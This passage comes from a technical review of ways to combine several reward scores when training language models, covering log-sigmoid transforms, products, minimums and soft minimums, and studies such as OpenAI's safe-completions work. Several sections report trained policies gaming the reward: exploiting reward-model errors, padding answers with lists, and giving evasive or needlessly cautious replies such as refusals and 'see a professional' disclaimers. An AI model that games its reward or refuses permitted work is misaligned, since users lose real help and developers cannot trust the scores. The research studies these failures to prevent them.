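apart from a constant for the prompt. Training on the transformed sum multiplies it by p₁ × p₂. Odds have no upper limit, so a near-certain pass on one property can make up for a likely failure on the other. A probability never exceeds 1, so the product can be no larger than its smallest factor.

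Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses. The first has a 90% chance of passing on each property, and the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The first response's odds are 9 and 9, and the second's are about 0.82 and 99. Both pairs multiply to about 81, so raw addition leaves the ratio between the two responses where it was in the base policy. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed sum shifts the ratio towards the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. With γ at 0.1, that factor would be nearly 400, while raw addition would still leave the ratio unchanged.

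The four replies to the request for a private email address show the same thing. Their invented scores already use zero as the reference value, so the sigmoid converts each score directly into a pass probability.

| Reply | Chance of passing on helpfulness | Chance of passing on harmlessness | Product of the odds | Product of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the private address | 95% | 27% | 7.4 | 0.26 |
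| Declines, and suggests writing to the person's public office | 73% | 73% | 7.4 | 0.53 |
| Refuses flatly | 12% | 95% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Changes the subject | 12% | 73% | 0.4 | 0.09 |

If the base policy gives the four replies equally often and γ is 1, the policy trained on the raw sum supplies the address 41% of the time and suggests the public office, the one reply that is good on both properties, also 41% of the time. The policy trained on the transformed sum supplies the address 26% of the time and suggests the public office 54% of the time. It also stays slightly closer to the base policy (a KL divergence of 0.24, compared with 0.29), though its two average scores add up to less (1.62, compared with 1.79).

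The slope of log σ(z) determines how much a small improvement in a property adds to the sum. It equals 1 − σ(z), the chance that the response fails on that property. The reply that supplies the address has a 73% chance of failing on harmlessness and a 5% chance of failing on helpfulness, so a small improvement in harmlessness adds about 15 times as much as an equal improvement in helpfulness. For the public-office reply, the two add the same amount. The transformed sum therefore acts like a weighted sum whose weights change with each response, with more weight on the weaker property.

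### Compensation far below the reference

The rule stops working as a conjunction when a response is almost certain to fail on both properties. Both slopes are then close to 1, so the transformed sum is almost the same as the plain sum of the centred rewards. For example, responses with centred scores of (−4, −4) and (−6, −2) have a 0.032% and a 0.029% chance of passing on both properties. At γ = 1, the probability of the first response relative to the second rises by a factor of only about 1.1, although the second is far worse on one property.

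In the next table, a response starts with equal centred scores on two properties and then loses two points on one of them. The last column gives the gain on the other property that would restore the original utility. Under raw addition, this gain is always two points.

| Starting score on both properties | Chance of passing on both | Gain that offsets a two-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | None is large enough |
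| 0 | 25% | None is large enough |
| −2 | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| −4 | 0.03% | 2.1 |
| −6 | 0.0006% | 2.01 |

This is consistent with the theorem, because the goal is to produce responses that pass on every property, and two responses that will almost certainly fail are nearly equal by that standard. But a developer may also care how badly a response fails. If every reply the policy gives to a dangerous request is far below the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, a gain in helpfulness will offset an almost equal loss in harmlessness in the transformed sum.

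On the straight part of the curve, the log-sigmoid also rewards each improvement at nearly the full rate. It therefore keeps the partial credit that a weighted sum gives, which a strict pass-or-fail rule would remove.

### The reference value

The reference value determines which part of the curve a response falls on. If it is too high, nearly every response falls on the straight part and the transformation has little effect. If it is too low, the utility levels off while the responses are still poor. Wang and colleagues advise choosing a value that represents a good response, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

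For harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal does not work as a standard of helpfulness, so for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the rewards that the base policy's responses receive on each prompt. They estimated it by sampling 64 responses per prompt and training one predictor for the mean reward and another for the standard deviation. If the rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution, any percentile is the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. Adding 0.7 standard deviations, for example, gives roughly the 75th percentile.

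When there are several properties, the reference values also control the balance between them, as weights otherwise would. Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights because they see no clear interpretation for a weight on a log-probability. Lowering the reference value for one property makes its transformed reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other properties.

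The choice of reference value can change which response ranks first. In the email example, the public-office reply is about twice as likely as the address reply to pass on both properties. If the developer lowers the harmlessness reference by 1.5 points, the public-office reply has a 68% chance of passing both and the address reply has a 59% chance. If the developer lowers it by 3 points, the chances are 72% and 84%, so the reply that gives away a stranger's address ranks first. The theorem holds for all three reference values because it takes the definition of "good" as given.

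### Tests on one property

Wang and colleagues used the first batch of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with half of each set for training reward models and the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward models were versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small member of a Google model family from 2023. They first trained it to imitate the preferred responses in the helpfulness data, which gave them the base policy. They then trained it for 20,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update and trains a second model, the critic, to predict rewards. They repeated the PPO training with several values of γ to compare policies at similar distances from the base policy.

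Two models were used to evaluate the results. The first was a reward model trained on the same preference data but based on T5-XXL, which is much larger than T5-base. A response won on helpfulness if it scored above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses, and on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. The second was a prompted PaLM 2 model, which compared a response from the trained policy with one from the base policy. It compared each pair eight times in each order, and the majority result determined the winner.

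The policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward, with either evaluator and at every distance from the base policy. Their rewards were also less spread out, with fewer extremely high or very low scores, as expected from the slope of the curve.

Wang and colleagues also counted two shortcuts that raise the reward without improving the response. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward often formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to see a professional, much as the early Anthropic policies had recommended therapy. Both shortcuts were much less common after training on the transformed reward. But the researchers chose the words for the second count, such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police", by looking at the output of a policy trained on the raw reward, so the count could have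 missed a different shortcut in the policies trained on the transformed reward.

They then tested the two parts of the transformation separately, on the helpfulness task only. Subtracting the reference value without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference value gave worse results than the raw reward. Without the subtraction, the arbitrary offset determines how soon the utility levels off on each prompt. The improvement therefore needs both parts, at least for helpfulness.

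### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness together

The main test compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of the raw rewards. Wang and colleagues say they tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the weighted sum and reported the best, which was 0.5 for best-of-k sampling (with k up to 191) and 0.6 for PPO. Their training settings list PPO runs only for weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so they may have tried the full range only for best-of-k. For the transformed sum, they set both references to the base policy's median in the best-of-k test. In the PPO test, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the weighted sum had worked better with a higher weight on helpfulness. They note that these choices are probably not the best possible.

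A response won if the T5-XXL evaluator scored it above the base policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. By this measure, the transformed sum clearly outperformed the best weighted sum under best-of-k and PPO. The gap was largest for PPO policies far from the base policy, where the weighted sum's win rate fell.

When Wang and colleagues plotted the two rewards against each other, responses from the transformed sum clustered where the rewards were similar, while the weighted sum produced more responses with one high reward and one much lower one. Adding raw rewards also made reward hacking worse than with helpfulness alone. The policy pushed its harmlessness scores very high and made up for the lost helpfulness by exploiting errors in the helpfulness reward model.

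The transformation could help by limiting reward hacking or by preventing compensation, and the PPO results don't separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues point to the best-of-k results as evidence for the second. Best-of-k keeps the output close to the base policy, which leaves little room for reward hacking. Even at k = 191, the KL divergence is at most about 4.3, whereas some of the PPO policies reached 14.

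Best-of-k uses only the ranking of the sampled responses, and an increasing transformation of a single reward cannot change that ranking. If there were only one property, the transformed and raw rewards would therefore always pick the same response. Any difference in the best-of-k results with two properties must come from the way the rule combines their rewards.

That makes it fairly clear that the transformed sum more often finds responses that pass on both properties. The experiment cannot show whether developers should want this, because it counts a response as a win only if it passes on both. Although the weighted sum's weight was tuned to this criterion, the transformed sum was designed to meet this kind of criterion. The match between design and criterion was even closer in the best-of-k test, where the criterion used the same percentile as the reference values. A developer who would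 accept a small loss of helpfulness for a large gain in harmlessness would need a different measure, and the weighted sum might do better on it.

The evaluator, T5-XXL, is another weakness because it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. It is much larger than they are, so it can catch some errors peculiar to T5-base. But if the crowdworkers favored evasive answers too much, both models probably picked up that bias. The PaLM 2 evaluator provided a partly independent check in the tests on one property, but the main comparison on two properties relied on T5-XXL. No human raters judged the outputs.

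The choice of prompts also limits the result. Wang and colleagues used only helpfulness prompts when training for both properties, to avoid the over-cautious policies that Bai and colleagues had described. The policy was therefore trained on few of the requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most.

### Later work on sigmoid transformations

The most direct retest of the transformation uses a single reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of limiting reward hacking, including their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR subtracts a reference reward and applies the sigmoid but does not take the logarithm, so the policy trains on the pass probability itself. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten reference responses. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from 2024, with PPO on a general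 preference dataset, then used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained policies with the starting model. The table gives some of the results. Win rates are adjusted for response length, and 50% means no improvement on the starting model.

| Reward used in training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score on MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
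| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid-centred transformation | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid-centred transformation prevented the collapse that the raw reward caused, but it hardly improved on the starting model. During training, the reward kept rising while the model's win rate fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. Fu and colleagues argue that a training reward should be bounded, because very large values make it hard for the critic to learn. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, so a response 20 points below the reference gets a utility of −20.

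The weak KL penalty may explain part of the disappointing result. Fu and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.005, less than a quarter of the smallest value that Wang and colleagues had used for the transformed helpfulness reward. At 0.005, raising a response's chance of passing from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its ideal odds by about 6, compared with 1.01 at γ = 1, so the transformation does much less to discourage chasing extreme scores. Fu and colleagues also tried only one version of the transformation, with the reference at the 85th percentile. Their result is good evidence against using the transformation with a very weak penalty, but weaker evidence against using it as Wang and colleagues did.

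Two other findings support parts of the original argument. Sigmoid-type transformations worked much better when Fu and colleagues first subtracted a reference reward, and a single reference response was enough. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' test of the log-sigmoid without centring. The reward model's pass probabilities also matched the judge's win rates only up to about 0.8. Above that, a higher probability was little indication of better quality, which is a reason to give small differences among the highest scores little influence.

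The benefit of PAR varied with the algorithm and the model. On the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data, PPO with the raw reward collapsed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 and on Llama3.1-8B, while PAR kept both stable. With GRPO, which has no critic, the difference was smaller. Llama3.1-8B finished with a win rate of about 62% under PAR and 52% with the raw reward, but on Qwen3-4B-Base the raw reward did slightly better, with 84% against 81% for PAR. The need for a bounded reward may therefore be partly due to PPO's use of a critic.

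PAR works well with one reward, but it can't replace the log-sigmoid when there are several. The sum of two pass probabilities is the expected number of properties on which the response passes, so a high probability on one property can make up for a low probability on the other. A response with chances of 99% and 1% gets a total of 1.00, while a response with 45% on both gets only 0.90, even though the first passes on both properties about 1% of the time and the second about 20%. Taking the logarithm of each probability before adding turns the sum into a conjunction, but it also removes the lower limit that Fu and colleagues recommend.

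*InfAlign* (2024) uses a related transformation. It converts the reward to a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the base policy's rewards, then applies a function suited to how the developer will sample from the model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also transform rewards before adding them, but they use a curve taken from economics, and in their main test they applied it only to harmlessness.

### Use with rubrics, and the missing replication

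Many developers now have a judge model check a response against a rubric. For each criterion, the judge gives a probability of answering "Yes, the response meets it" and a probability of answering "No". The log-odds of the two answers are zero when these probabilities are equal. As with labels on single responses, the developer therefore needs no reference response to set the zero point. The transformed sum is the sum of the log-probabilities of "Yes".

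Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far such log-odds can be from zero in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average difference between met and unmet criteria was about 22, and it varied widely between criteria. A failed criterion can therefore be far down the straight part of the log-sigmoid, where the penalty grows in proportion to the judge's confidence. A trivial failure identified with high confidence could receive a larger penalty than a serious but less certain one.

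Fan and colleagues also compared ways of adding up the judgements. On one dataset, adding the log-odds ranked every response in a group correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the sigmoid probabilities did so 74.6% of the time, and counting yes-or-no verdicts only 31.4%, because verdicts produce many ties. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting another. The small advantage of log-odds over probabilities therefore doesn't show which method best identifies responses that meet every criterion.

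Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness with models from 2025 or 2026. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of training on several objectives, including a weighted sum and a smoothed Tchebycheff function, but not the log-sigmoid sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a conjunction on rubrics by grouping criteria that must all hold. It changes only the combination rule, keeping the criteria and the training algorithm fixed. Its groups use yes-or-no verdicts, which give no credit for coming close.

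Lu and Jiang's results suggest that the 2024 finding may not carry over to current models. They trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the model trained with the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, seven of those eight improved all three objectives, while the weighted sum still reduced accuracy. If the ranking of combination rules can change that much between two small models from the same family, a comparison on one PaLM 2 model from 2023 is weak evidence about current models.

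## Multiplying the scores or following the weakest one

The transformed sum adds the logarithms of the pass probabilities, so it has no lower limit. A developer can instead train on the product of the probabilities, which stays between 0 and 1. A developer can also use only a response's lowest score as the reward, or give that score the most weight while still counting the others.

Suppose two responses have scores between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first scores 0.95 and 0.3, and the second scores 0.6 on both.

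| Rule | (0.95, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Product | 0.285 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The sum ranks the first response higher, and the other three rules rank the second higher. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, so for a fixed number of properties it ranks responses in the same order as the product. The two differ when the number of properties changes from prompt to prompt, as it can with rubrics. A response that scores 0.9 on every property has a product of 0.81 with two properties and 0.35 with ten, but its geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases.

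If we divide the sum by the number of scores, all these rules except the plain product are power means. A power mean is Xiong and Singh's p-norm with equal weights. The geometric mean is its limit as p approaches 0, and lies between the average (p = 1) and the minimum. In the example, the second response scores higher than the first when p is below about 0.72.

A product still allows some compensation. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 have the same product as two scores of 0.6, and only a score of exactly zero cannot be made up for. The minimum allows no compensation, but it depends only on the lowest score, so it rates (0.95, 0.3) no higher than (0.3, 0.3).

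Like the p-norm, multiplication needs non-negative scores, since −2 and −3 would give a product of 6. Its ranking also depends on where zero lies. If a developer added more than 1.5 to all four scores in the example, the product would rank the first response higher, as the sum does. But changing a score's units doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling every harmlessness score doubles every product, whereas in a sum it would double the weight on harmlessness.

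### The product and its logarithm

If a response has helpfulness h and harmlessness s, and the utility is their product hs, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the base policy's probability of the response by exp(hs/γ), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the utility is log(hs), the factor is (hs)^(1/γ). In the example, both utilities raise the odds of the second response against the first, but the logarithm raises them more. At γ = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.08 with the product and 1.26 with the logarithm. At γ = 0.1, the factors are 2.1 and 10.

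The two objectives differ most on responses that score zero on one property. Training on the logarithm removes these responses completely, because zero to any positive power is zero. Training on the product multiplies their probability by exp(0), which is 1, so the probability of even a perfect response rises relative to theirs by a factor of only exp(1/γ). That factor is about 2.7 at γ = 1 and 22,000 at γ = 0.1. With a strong KL penalty, a policy trained on the product can therefore keep giving responses that score zero on harmlessness.

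If h and s are independent pass probabilities, the average of their product hs is the share of the policy's responses that pass on both properties. A policy that gives responses scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often therefore averages 0, while one whose responses always score (0.45, 0.45) averages 0.20. The product is also bounded above and below, as Fu and colleagues recommend for training with PPO, but it barely distinguishes between bad responses. Products of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01 as rewards, whereas using their logarithms at γ = 1 changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of 100.

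### Why several low scores weaken the signal

The product rule of calculus gives the effect of a small change in the scores:

∇(hs) = s · ∇h + h · ∇s.

With n properties, each property's term is its own change multiplied by all the other scores:

∇(r₁r₂…rₙ) = Σᵢ (∏ⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ) · ∇rᵢ.

The training algorithm compares the rewards of sampled responses and doesn't take derivatives of the scores, but the formula shows how much a small difference in one score changes the reward. Near (0.95, 0.3), a small gain in harmlessness counts at 0.95 of its size and an equal gain in helpfulness at 0.3, so the weaker property gets about three times as much weight. The logarithm of the product weights the two properties in the same ratio, but its slopes are 1/s for harmlessness and 1/h for helpfulness, here 3.3 and 1.05, and they grow as the scores fall.

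When scores are multiplied, a gain on one property adds less to the reward if the other scores are low. If a response scores 0.2 on each of five properties, a small gain on one of them raises the product by only 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, times that gain. If one score is zero, improving the others leaves the product at zero, and if two are zero, so does improving any single property. A weak policy may produce mostly such responses early in training, when the partial credit from a weighted sum would be most useful. An algorithm such as GRPO can magnify small differences in reward by dividing them by the spread of rewards in the group, but it gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all zero.

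### OpenAI's safe-completions

The best-known example of multiplying reward scores is the safety training of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had trained earlier models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could fail with an example from o3, one of those earlier models. It gave full technical details for igniting a material used in fireworks when the request was neutrally worded, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

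Safe-completion training judges the response instead. One reward model gives it a safety score from 0, for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's policy, to 1, for full compliance. Another gives it a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h · s.

A response gets a high helpfulness score h if it does well at helping either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering useful alternatives.

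Counting indirect helpfulness fixes a problem with the product. Suppose the reply that supplies the private email address gets h = 1 and s = 0, and the flat refusal gets h = 0 and s = 1. Both products are zero, so training would not favor refusing over giving away the address. If the reply that suggests the public office gets h = 0.6 for indirect helpfulness and s = 1, its reward is 0.6, so the policy can get a positive reward safely. With these invented scores, a plain sum would also put that reply first, with 1.6 against 1 for each of the others. The two rules disagree on less extreme choices, such as (0.95, 0.3) against (0.6, 0.6), where only the sum favors the first.

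Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and general training recipe, all similar to those of OpenAI's o4-mini. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The test set held about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, about two-thirds of them on illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times.

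A reasoning model graded each response as safe or unsafe and each safe response from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. It also sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests with both legitimate and harmful uses). In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the other two, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

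The gain on malicious prompts is large partly because the grading scale gives credit for the same kind of indirect help that the training rewarded. A bare refusal gets 1, a response that only educates the user about safety gets 2, and one with concrete alternatives gets 3.

Unsafe responses also became less severe in both pairs. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The controlled models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness.

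Yuan and colleagues checked the automatic grades with human reviewers, who compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of responses they called clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

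This is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but it doesn't show that multiplying the scores produced the results. The two controlled models differed throughout their safety training. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model also learned from examples to choose between answering fully, giving limited high-level guidance, and refusing with alternatives. Its reward then judged responses by severity and counted indirect help. Yuan and colleagues don't report a model trained on the sum of the same two scores, which would isolate the effect of multiplying them.

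OpenAI was still pursuing safe completion in 2026, but it is unclear from its later publications whether it still multiplies the scores. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI confirmed that it had used safe-completions in those models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at "safely completing unsafe requests" and at avoiding needless refusals. But in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributes more robust refusals of cyberattack requests to "new training techniques" without giving a reward formula.

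### Smaller tests of products against sums

Three smaller studies compare a product with a sum more directly, though not on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to control smart-home devices, using a product in which a failure on one dimension can cancel the reward. It reports that replacing the product with a sum reduced overall accuracy by 4.62% with the same training data and number of steps.

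*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a response's quality by a measure of how much it differs from other responses to the same prompt. The product beat the sum on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, and did about as well on two other benchmarks. The paper's main argument for the product is that it avoids having to tune weights for the two scores or reconcile their units.

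The third comparison comes from *Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to solve problems without answer keys. The model answers a question, then rewrites the question and answers its own version. The training target is the answer that appears often under both wordings. To find it, the method takes the harmonic mean of each answer's two frequencies, which is the power mean with p = −1. An answer that appears 70% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other gets 0.09, while one that appears 35% of the time under both gets 0.35. Here both frequencies estimate the same thing, whether an answer is correct.

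The reward for rewriting and solving the question, by contrast, combines different properties. If the final answer doesn't match the target, the reward is zero. If it does, the reward is

(1 − w_f · format penalty) × (1 − w_d · diversity penalty),

where the penalties discourage badly formatted output and rewritings that change too little. For small penalties this is close to 1 minus the two weighted penalties, so the researchers built an additive reward with the same weights for comparison. On medium-difficulty problems from the MATH500 benchmark, the product learned slightly faster at first, but the two versions finished at a similar level. The paper also credits the product with "superior performance", a claim that its final results don't support.

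The test could hardly have shown a large difference, because most of the experiments set both weights to 0.1. If each penalty runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer with both penalties at their maximum gets 0.81 from the product and 0.80 from the sum. A wrong answer gets 0 from the product and between −0.2 and 0 from the sum. Correctness largely determines both rewards, so the similar results are weak evidence about cases where a sum lets one important property compensate for another.

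### The Inada transformation

A developer can also transform the individual scores before adding them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues based their Inada reward transformation on the Inada conditions in economics, which describe how much satisfaction a person gets from each extra unit of a good. A loaf of bread matters enormously to a starving person but very little to someone with a full pantry. The transformation similarly gives a large penalty when a property's score falls short and a small reward when it exceeds what is needed.

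The transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor β for scores below it and a curvature parameter for scores above it. In the version that worked best, the curve above the threshold was a logarithm:

f(r) = log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and f(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ.

They set the threshold τ to 0 and β to 2. A small improvement counts double just below the threshold and at its normal size just above it. It counts half its normal size at a score of 1 and a quarter at a score of 3. Below the threshold the curve is a straight line, so the penalty per point doesn't keep growing as scores fall, as it would under the full Inada conditions.

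In their main test, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to the raw helpfulness reward. With the original email scores, the reply that suggests the public office gets 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69, and the reply that supplies the private address gets 3 − 2 = 1. The two had tied under the plain sum. But each extra point of helpfulness still adds a full point to the total, so a reply that gave away the address and scored 4 on helpfulness would get 4 − 2 = 2 and rank first. Enough helpfulness can therefore still offset the harm, though it takes more than under the plain sum.

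They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, on the Anthropic data with helpfulness prompts. A larger Gemma model then compared the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The table shows the results for the full transformation and for versions with one part removed. Win rates exclude ties, and preference rates count each tie as half a win.

| Transformation of the harmlessness reward | Win rate, harmlessness | Win rate, helpfulness | Preference rate, harmlessness | Preference rate, helpfulness |
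|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper below the threshold, flattening above | 75% | 52% | 61% | 52% |
| Flattening above only | 88% | 7% | 57% | 27% |
| Steeper below only | 65% | 60% | 57% | 59% |

The full transformation improved harmlessness with no loss of helpfulness. In the harmlessness comparisons, the transformed model won about 34%, lost 11% and tied 55%, so the size of the improvement depends on how ties are counted.

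The ablation suggests that most of the benefit comes from the steeper penalty. With that penalty alone, the average preference rate over the two properties was 58%, slightly above the full transformation's 56.5%. With the flattening alone, the model became evasive and its helpfulness collapsed. This is hard to explain from the shape of the curve, since flattening should weaken the pressure towards harmlessness.

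The comparison has two other weaknesses. The plain sum weighted both properties equally, so the steeper penalty also raised the weight on harmlessness below the threshold. A weighted sum might have produced some of the same gain. The baseline also showed severe reward hacking, and one response to a question about hot-dog toppings was a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. As with the log-sigmoid experiments, the improvement may come from limiting reward hacking as well as from balancing the properties.

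The fixed threshold can also be lenient on one prompt and strict on another, unless something aligns the arbitrary offsets in their rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set a separate reference value for each prompt to remove its offset. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used zero for every prompt and consider a threshold chosen by experiment more principled.

### A soft minimum

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, propose a rule that can move gradually from the average to the minimum. The three researchers, who work at Apple, apply it inside a GRPO-like algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. For every property, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Group Decoupled Policy Optimization (GDPO), the method they build on, averages these standardised scores to get the advantage, which decides how strongly training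 reinforces each response. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum. If a response has standardised scores z₁ to z_M on M properties, its advantage is

A = −(1/k) · log[ (exp(−kz₁) + … + exp(−kz_M)) / M ].

The exponential gives lower scores more influence, and k controls how much more. As k approaches 0, A approaches the average of the scores, and as k grows, A approaches the lowest score.

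For small k there is a simpler approximation. Write each score as the response's average μ plus a deviation δⱼ. The factor exp(−kμ) comes out of the sum and contributes μ to A. Each remaining term, exp(−kδⱼ), is roughly 1 − kδⱼ + k²δⱼ²/2. The deviations average zero and their squares average the variance σ², so the terms average 1 + k²σ²/2. Since log(1 + y) is close to y when y is small,

A ≈ μ − (k/2)σ².

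The soft minimum is therefore roughly the average score minus a penalty for unevenness. The next table applies both formulas to a response with standardised scores of 2 and −1. A response that scores 0.5 on both properties gets 0.5 in every row.

| k | Soft minimum | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| 1 | −0.36 | −0.63 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −1.75 |
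| Approaching infinity | −1 | No lower limit |

At k = 2, the penalty equals the variance, and it takes the result below the response's worst score. The result can also rise when a response gets worse. Here, lowering the first score from 2 to 1 while leaving the other unchanged raises the result from −1.75 to −1. With the soft minimum, lowering a score always lowers the result, because each score has a positive weight, exp(−kzⱼ) divided by the sum of all such terms. At k = 1, the weights for the original scores in this example are about 5% on the high score and 95% on the low one.

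The soft minimum also belongs to the power-mean family. A is the logarithm of the power mean of the exp(zⱼ) with p = −k, and the exponentials are needed because standardised scores can be negative. At p = 0 the power mean becomes the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average of the z scores. GDPO's average therefore also corresponds to a product, just as adding raw Bradley-Terry rewards corresponds to multiplying odds. Whether a product protects the weakest property depends on which quantities the developer multiplies.

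### RVPO on medical rubrics

In the main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 300 steps on 20,000 medical prompts, each with a rubric of 5 to 17 criteria. GPT-4o mini judged whether a response met each criterion. For the soft minimum, k rose from 0.5 to 2 during training. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with rubrics that physicians helped to validate. The table gives average scores over five runs, first at each run's best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

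| Rule | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Average of standardised scores (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
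| Average minus variance | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum beat GDPO in every column, but its lead over the best simpler rule was usually small. At the best checkpoint, it tied with the plain minimum on the 3B model and was within 0.001 of the weighted sum on the 7B model. On the 14B model it led the plain minimum by 0.011, less than the standard deviation of its own five runs (0.017). A single overall verdict, which needs no combination rule, came almost as close to the soft minimum as these simpler rules did.

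The differences were larger at the end of training, after every method had fallen from its best score. On the 14B model, the soft minimum kept most of its gains, while GDPO and the weighted sum lost more than three-quarters of theirs. But on the 7B model, the variance penalty and the single verdict both finished slightly ahead of the soft minimum. A developer who tests checkpoints regularly can stop before the decline, so the best scores are the more relevant comparison. Those scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because Montero and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmark.

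The results also depend heavily on k. In single runs on the 7B model, a schedule that took k from 0.5 to 2 finished with a score of 0.204, while one from 1 to 2 finished at zero. A constant k of 5 reached the highest peak, 0.241, before falling to 0.095. Montero and colleagues chose the 0.5-to-2 schedule for its final score on this model and then used it unchanged on the other two sizes, so the 3B and 14B results are a fairer test.

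A weighted average was also competitive once the weights took effect. Each criterion had a priority, such as "essential" or "optional", but weighting a score before standardising it has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after standardising, GDPO finished at 0.213 in a single 7B run, compared with 0.204 for the soft minimum, though the soft minimum peaked higher (0.230 against 0.213). Much of GDPO's poor performance may therefore come from losing the weights.

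### Two properties, and an unreliable judge

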